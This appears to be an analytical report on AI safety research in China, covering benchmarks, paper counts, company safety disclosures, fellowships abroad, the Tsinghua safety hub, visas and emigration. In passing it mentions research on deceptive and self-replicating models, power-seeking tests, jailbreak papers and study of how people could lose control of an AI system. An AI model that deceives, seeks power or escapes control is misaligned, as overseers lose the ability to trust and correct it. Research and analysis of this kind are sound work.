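A search for "safety benchmark" would find Chinese benchmarks that test for different things. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES, one of Concordia's own examples, tests models for harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony. This gives some support to the objection that much of this research helps companies satisfy the censors. But the same laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation, and a test from Tianjin University covers power-seeking and self-awareness.

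Robustness papers are harder to classify, because the same defence can block both instructions for making a bomb and discussion of a banned political subject. The researchers may care about only one of these uses, or just enjoy the technical problem. Alignment and robustness were the largest categories in Concordia's database in 2024, so the overlap could affect a large part of the total, though it affects papers on deception or self-replication much less. Someone could measure the overlap by recording which harms a random sample of the papers test, but nobody appears to have done this.

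The overlap matters most when people use the counts as evidence of what Chinese scientists believe. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) cited the growing number of research papers as part of the evidence that China shares Western concerns about catastrophic risk. He was wise to also rely on public statements and government documents, because a paper on jailbreaks doesn't show that its authors fear a catastrophe. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

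### What companies publish

The number of safety papers is a poor guide to how carefully companies test their products. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers published safety tests for just 3.6 per cent of model releases during a period when the number of safety papers was rising quickly. It counted only specific results for a named model, not general claims that a company had tested for safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

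This result also depends on what one counts. According to The Cognitive Revolution, five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. That figure and the 3.6 per cent of models can both be accurate, because a company that has tested one model out of a hundred counts as one of the five but adds very little to a percentage of releases.

### Papers are not people

No one seems to have published a reliable count of AI safety researchers in China. Concordia's list of 24 key groups implies at least 24 senior researchers with several safety papers each, but it doesn't show how many students and staff work under them, or how much time any of them spend on safety.

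The number of papers doesn't show how many people work on safety. At 55 papers a month, China would produce 660 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has six authors and each author works on three papers a year. That would make 1,320 people. If they spend a fifth of their time on safety, they do the work of 264 full-time researchers; if they spend half, they do the work of 660. Any of these numbers could be badly wrong, because a professor may sign a dozen papers a year while a student writes one and then leaves safety research.

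Output is also concentrated. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. The article describes safety in China as "more of a hobby" than a career, with few paid posts outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. The field can still produce hundreds of papers a year because professors and doctoral students can write them without dedicated AI safety jobs.

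## Fellowships, courses and jobs for Chinese science and engineering students, 2023 to 2026

Universities do most of China's AI safety research, according to Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution, so Chinese students usually enter the field by joining a professor's group. They can also apply for research fellowships in Singapore, Britain or the United States. In July 2026, Tsinghua opened a hub that plans to send its students to such places. None of these programmes seems to have published how many Chinese students it has trained or what they did next.

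### Research groups and jobs in China

Chinese students enter a master's programme through a national examination, unless their university ranks them highly enough to recommend them for admission without it. Many write to a possible supervisor before they apply, because the supervisor's interests will largely determine what they work on. 80,000 Hours advises people at the start of their careers to choose a group that already does safety research.

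The groups 80,000 Hours suggests would teach students quite different things. Students at Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab could learn to train language models with methods like Safe RLHF, while those in Quanshi Zhang's laboratory in Shanghai would study what happens inside a neural network. Fu Jie's project at Shanghai AI Lab works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and might suit someone who prefers logic to experiments. 80,000 Hours also lists groups at Tsinghua and Fudan. It gives no figures for the number of places, pay or students' later careers.

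Shanghai AI Lab trains some doctoral students jointly with universities, which award the degrees. The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, where many of the people who created ForesightSafety Bench work, could offer similar joint training. According to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Students at all three institutions could in principle find a supervisor there.

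Courses such as BIMSA's can teach a student the basics before she chooses a supervisor. Paid jobs for people who have finished their training are much scarcer. For example, ByteDance's new safety department and Concordia AI initially planned to hire fewer than 20 people between them in 2026.

Fangcun AI, the private safety company, is another possible employer. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, complains in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that researchers mostly look for flaws in finished products and then try to fix them. He would probably be more interested in an applicant who knows how to build safety into a model from the start than in one who only knows how to attack it.

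### Tsinghua's AI safety hub

The Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) opened at Tsinghua's College of AI in mid-July 2026, a few days before WAIC. Tsinghua reported the launch in its Chinese-language news on 21 July. Labenz attended the launch and could find no report of it in English.

Speakers at the launch repeatedly named two models for the hub, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Both provide offices where safety researchers work alongside one another and meet visitors. The organisers said they had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. One of the five founding board members is a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua to help lead the hub.

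Foreign researchers will be able to apply for residencies, and the hub will pay for its own students to visit hubs abroad. If this works, a Tsinghua student could do a project with an experienced alignment researcher in Berkeley, then return to a supervisor and colleagues in Beijing. Students who watched Concordia AI's early lectures had no such arrangement. Labenz doesn't report how many students the hub will send, how it will choose them or how long they will stay.

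### Technical fellowships abroad

MATS, an American educational non-profit, runs the best-known technical fellowship, also called MATS, three times a year. Fellows work with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, according to its call for autumn 2026. People of any nationality can apply, and about half of the fellows are international. After the main programme, fellows can seek an extension, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of their work. MATS reports in one post that about 75 per cent continue and in another that more than 80 per cent do, though the figures may refer to different cohorts.

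The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) designed its fellowship to bring together researchers from East and West. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* lists mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Concordia AI as well as Oxford and the National University of Singapore, so a fellow from China could meet a future Chinese employer through the programme. Applicants need a record of strong technical research, according to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, so it doesn't suit most undergraduates as a first step. The first cohort started on 21 September 2026 and finishes on 4 December, so there are no results yet.

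Anthropic also runs a fellowship in which its researchers supervise empirical projects. The listing *AI Safety Fellow* allows remote work only from the United States, Britain or Canada, so a student would have to leave China to take part.

| Programme | Length | Money | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, with possible extensions of 6 to 12 months | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing | Berkeley or London |
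| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | 11 weeks | S$5,000 a month (roughly US$3,900), plus up to US$30,000 per project for computing | Singapore |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Paid, full-time | London or Berkeley, or remote within three countries |

MATS and SASH also cover housing and travel. The money for computing matters almost as much as the stipend, because students can rarely afford to train or test large models themselves.

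Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is for people who already work full-time on AI safety. It covers housing and travel, and lets visitors work near more than 100 researchers. A doctoral student from the Tsinghua hub might qualify, but someone who had only taken a course would not. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship places scientists and engineers from around the world with safety organisations for several months, which makes it more like MATS.

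A student who can't move abroad could try a part-time programme. In *Our Fellowship*, from the Future Impact Group (FIG), participants assist an experienced researcher for 5 to 10 hours a week over 12 weeks, mostly online. This fits around a degree but totals only 60 to 120 hours, about two to three weeks of full-time work.

Singapore also has a longer route. AI Singapore (2026), a national research programme, offers doctoral students of any nationality up to S$6,700 a month. It supports AI research of all kinds, so the student would have to find a supervisor interested in safety. Hong Kong's government has a similar scheme for doctorates in every subject, open to applicants from anywhere. Both take several years, but they end with a qualification that any university or company will recognise.

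### Training for policy work on China

Some programmes that mention China train people to study governments rather than AI models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Max Tegmark helped found, has funded doctorates on relations between the United States and China over AI. According to the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive five years of tuition, a $10,000 research fund, and $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada.

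This is very different from technical training. One suggested topic is whether contacts between scientists could help the United States and China share safety technology, as such contacts sometimes did with nuclear weapons. Another is whether countries could agree to limit military AI when it looks so much like civilian AI.

The institute lists five fellows for 2025 and 2026, at King's College London, Johns Hopkins, Southern Denmark, Cambridge and Oxford. None is at a Chinese university. One fellow is Oskar Galeev, probably the Galeev who co-wrote Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models. The institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its fellowships. The pause also covers its technical fellowships, so it doesn't seem to be aimed at work on China.

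The Safe AI Forum, which promotes cooperation on AI risk between China and the West, supervises policy fellows through MATS. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, applicants should have a good understanding of Chinese AI institutions, international summits and the main severe risks. Fellows choose a project from a shortlist in their first week. They might study how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, or how people could lose control of an AI system.

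A Chinese engineering student would understand some of the technical risks and could read official documents in Chinese, but her degree would have taught her little about ministries or treaties. She could start with the *China x AI Reference list*, which grew out of a six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023.

Technical graduates may have an advantage for policy jobs in China. 80,000 Hours says that think tanks there typically prefer undergraduate degrees in computer science, AI or electronic engineering over humanities degrees, and that a further degree in public policy helps. But more than six months of study abroad may disqualify someone from certain public-sector jobs, such as police posts. If the authorities counted a fellowship as study, ten weeks at MATS would be within the limit, but even the shortest extension would put a fellow over it.

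Some policy students also go to China to study. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from a research programme in Cambridge, lists James Zhang, a Princeton computer science graduate who was about to start a scholarship at Tsinghua. He studied how to respond to emergencies caused by frontier AI, and gave his project a title in both English and Chinese. Because of cases like his, counting fellows with a connection to China would not give the number of Chinese students.

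### China's law on foreign non-profit groups

Since 2017 a foreign non-profit group has had two legal ways to work in mainland China. It can register an office with the police if a Chinese organisation in its field agrees to be its official supervisor. Or it can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner, such as a university, and the partner files the plans with the authorities in advance. A group that has done neither may not pay someone in China to act on its behalf, so it can't, for example, send a student at Peking University money to run a reading group. The rules also apply to groups from Hong Kong.

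Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or research institutes come under separate rules, which gives a hub inside Tsinghua a large advantage over a foreign charity trying to do the same work. Fellowships in Singapore or Berkeley avoid most of the problem because the training takes place outside the mainland, but an organiser who held selection events in Beijing would have to consider the law again.

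### Why funders are cautious

A funder has other reasons to avoid even legal student programmes in China. American politicians might accuse it of helping a rival, and its money could bring suspicion on the students. Results would also be hard to check from abroad. 80,000 Hours suggests that some Western companies avoid engaging with China for fear of bad publicity or a political reaction. Charities have reputations to protect too. Few funders publicly explain why they didn't make a grant, so it is hard to say how often these concerns are the reason.

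Chinese donors have not filled the gap. Labenz says that Chinese non-profits need stricter government approval than American ones and mostly provide uncontroversial services, and that donors rarely support speculative ideas. The Tsinghua hub may be an exception. The organisers told the audience that its funding came from neither the government nor the university, so Labenz guessed it was philanthropic. If he is right, other Chinese donors may be willing to support safety research when a famous university runs it.

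### Visas and research security

Most foreign fellowships require a visa and leave little time to get one. MATS closed applications for autumn 2026 on 7 June and started on 28 September, 16 weeks later. SASH left just over ten weeks between its deadline and its start. Interviews and selection take up part of that time, so a student could lose her place if a consulate delayed her visa by two months.

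MATS offers help with American J-1 exchange-visitor visas. A version of its call on an academic mailing list mentions immigration support only for the Berkeley office. Chinese students face an additional obstacle in the United States. In May 2020 a presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of turning civilian technology to military use. The US government did not publish a list of these institutions, so applicants could not be sure in advance whether their university was one of them.

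Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for Chinese students who want to take a postgraduate degree in AI, according to 80,000 Hours.

Research-security rules can also limit a student's choices after she has a visa. 80,000 Hours lists BAAI, Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime as possible places to do safety research in China, but all four are under US trade restrictions. A student may therefore have to choose between getting experience at home and preserving her opportunities in the United States.

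### Access to American models

Safety researchers often need to study the most capable models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

Relations worsened in July 2026. According to the *Global Times* article *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put tracking code into Claude Code, its programming tool. The code was meant to catch people "distilling" its models, or using their answers to train a rival model. A vulnerability database under China's industry ministry then warned of a security backdoor in the tool. The *Global Times* quotes an anonymous Chinese security expert who calls the code a deliberate attack on China, but doesn't quote Anthropic's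 side. A student in China who installs and uses Claude Code might now get into trouble with both Anthropic and her university.

These limits inconvenience people who want to test American models, though Shanghai AI Lab still included five in its February 2026 report. They matter less for research that examines or retrains a model's parameters, which requires an open-weight model anyway. Some of the best of these models are Chinese, so a student returning from a fellowship could continue such a project in Beijing without asking an American company for access.

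### Pay compared with industry

A MATS fellow earns $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year. During an extension the stipend rises to $7,680 a month, equivalent to $92,160 a year. Lao Mein guessed in 2023 that Chinese graduates earned from $30,000 to over $100,000 a year. If that is still roughly right, the stipend is generous for an ordinary graduate but wouldn't attract the strongest on pay alone. Salaries have probably risen since then, which would make the stipend less attractive.

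The length of a fellowship may matter more than its monthly pay. Large Chinese companies do much of their graduate recruitment in autumn, when both MATS and SASH are running. A final-year student might have to miss interviews for a permanent job to do ten or eleven weeks of well-paid research, with no guarantee of a safety job afterwards. Fellowships would be less risky if they ran in summer or let doctoral students return to a secure place.

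### How to tell whether a fellowship works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for a fellowship and 20 get in. Eighteen finish, and two years later 12 of the original 20 work on AI safety. The organisers could truthfully report a 90 per cent completion rate and 12 fellows working in the field, but some of those 12 would have entered it without the fellowship.

Nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. The best available guide is often the group of applicants who only just missed a place, since they were nearly as good and wanted the same thing. If *N* is the number of people accepted, *p*<sub>1</sub> the share of them in safety work two years later, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share of near-misses in safety work at that time, then:

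$$\text{additional researchers} = N \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

If 12 of the 20 people admitted to a programme work on safety, compared with 7 of 20 applicants who narrowly missed admission, the programme added 5 researchers. If it cost $1 million, that is $200,000 per additional researcher. Dividing the cost by all 12 fellows in safety work would give about $83,000, which makes the programme look more than twice as efficient as it was. The 20 include two people who dropped out, because excluding them would also make the programme look better than it was.

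Even this estimate is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one researcher fewer to 11 more, so an organiser would need several cohorts to be reasonably sure of any benefit. The applicants who narrowly missed a place were also probably a little weaker than the fellows, which makes the effect look too large. A programme could avoid this bias by choosing at random among the candidates it found hardest to rank.

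Scarce jobs create a different problem. If a company has one safety post and hires a fellow instead of a near-miss applicant, *p*<sub>1</sub> goes up and *p*<sub>0</sub> goes down, but the number of people in the field is the same either way. The fellow may be a better researcher, which a count of people would miss. Fellows could easily displace near-miss applicants like this in China, where there are so few posts.

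### What the published figures show

Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part in its programme since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent, or at least 130 people, have published work from it. That is a good result for a short fellowship, but the first fellows started less than two years ago, and Anthropic gives no comparison with rejected applicants. A fellow with good mentors and plenty of computing power might also publish a paper and then take a job outside AI safety.

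MATS's extension rate of 75 to more than 80 per cent is an even earlier measure, because MATS itself helps decide who continues. The rate suggests that most fellows do work their mentors consider worth supporting, but it doesn't show how many later find jobs that don't depend on fellowship money.

A smaller programme gives a rough idea of the competition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes three months of research in Cape Town for 10 fellows, at least one of them from China. The programme accepted about one applicant in 100. A programme this selective can choose people who already have excellent prospects, so many of them would probably have succeeded without it. The same is true of SASH, which asks for a research record. Constellation's visitors already work in safety when they arrive, so finding them in the field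 later would be almost no evidence of the fellowship's effect.

| What an evaluator needs | What the programmes have published |
|---|---|
| Applicants | About 1,000 for Cape Town, estimated from the acceptance rate |
| Fellows | 10 in Cape Town, over 200 at Anthropic |
| Early results | Over 65 per cent published at Anthropic; 75 to over 80 per cent extended at MATS |
| Safety work after two years | No figures for Chinese fellows |
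| Near-misses | No figures for Chinese applicants |

Even the number of Chinese fellows is missing. MATS says that about half its fellows are international, but this doesn't show how many came from China. Organisers may have a good reason not to publish a breakdown by nationality, because it could identify a person if only two or three fellows came from a country. Several programmes could protect fellows' privacy by publishing one combined figure for all their Chinese fellows.

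An evaluation for China would also have to record what work each person does, not just their job title. A former fellow who filters political content for a chatbot might have "AI safety" in her title, while one who studies deceptive models might not. It should also record the country where each person works, since a programme whose Chinese fellows all build careers in California has a different effect from one whose fellows return to Beijing.

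### Training abroad and emigration

Whether foreign fellowships help build the field in China depends on how much they increase students' chances of a safety career and how likely those students are to return. Suppose that 20 per cent of a group of strong students would go into safety work in China without a fellowship, and that training abroad raises the share who work on safety anywhere to 60 per cent. There would then be more safety researchers worldwide, but China would have more only if over a third of those researchers returned.

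The evidence on whether students return to China is mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced a group of researchers and found that 87 per cent stayed in the United States. If the trained students in the example returned at the same rate as that group, China would end up with about 8 safety researchers for every 100 students, instead of 20. But the people in that study already had research jobs in America, and a student on a ten-week visit has less to keep her there. A longer extension makes her more likely to find an American job, a partner or a doctoral place.

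Until December 2024, many Chinese J-1 visitors in technical fields had to spend two years at home before they could take up certain longer-term American visas. The State Department then removed China from the list of countries whose visitors faced this requirement because of their field, although those with government funding can still face it. The change made life easier for individual researchers and gave them less reason to return to China.

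China is also making a considerable effort to attract scientists. Tsinghua SIGS's *诚邀全球英才!欢迎依托清华大学深圳国际研究生院申报2026年度海外优青!* advertises a state fund that offers young scholars from abroad 1 to 3 million yuan over three years. The fund supports natural science and engineering in general, and foreigners without Chinese ancestry can apply. On 3 July 2026 Tsinghua announced that Omar Yaghi, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, was leaving Berkeley to lead a new AI institute at Tsinghua. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes his move as one of several recent high-profile ones from the United States to China. Scientists like Yaghi are far more senior than a fellow leaving MATS, but they will need younger researchers for their laboratories.

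But accepting Chinese state money can make it harder to go back to America. A 2022 American law excludes members of certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federally funded research, so a young scholar who might want to return to an American university would have to check whether the law covered her grant.

Someone who stays abroad can still help researchers in China by writing papers with them, supervising their students by video or explaining which foreign work is worth reading. 80,000 Hours recommends that people planning an academic career in China build contacts there by working with sympathetic laboratories and with Chinese professors overseas. Help from abroad does less to get Chinese companies to test their models properly, because that requires people inside the companies who can object to a release.

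The Tsinghua hub's plan therefore looks better for China than open recruitment by a foreign programme. Its students will still be working for a Tsinghua degree when they go abroad, so they have a strong reason to return. SASH's mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Concordia AI could also help by giving fellows contacts in China before they look for permanent work. Neither approach can do much about the shortage of posts. ByteDance is creating some, but the job it offers a returning fellow may be in San José.
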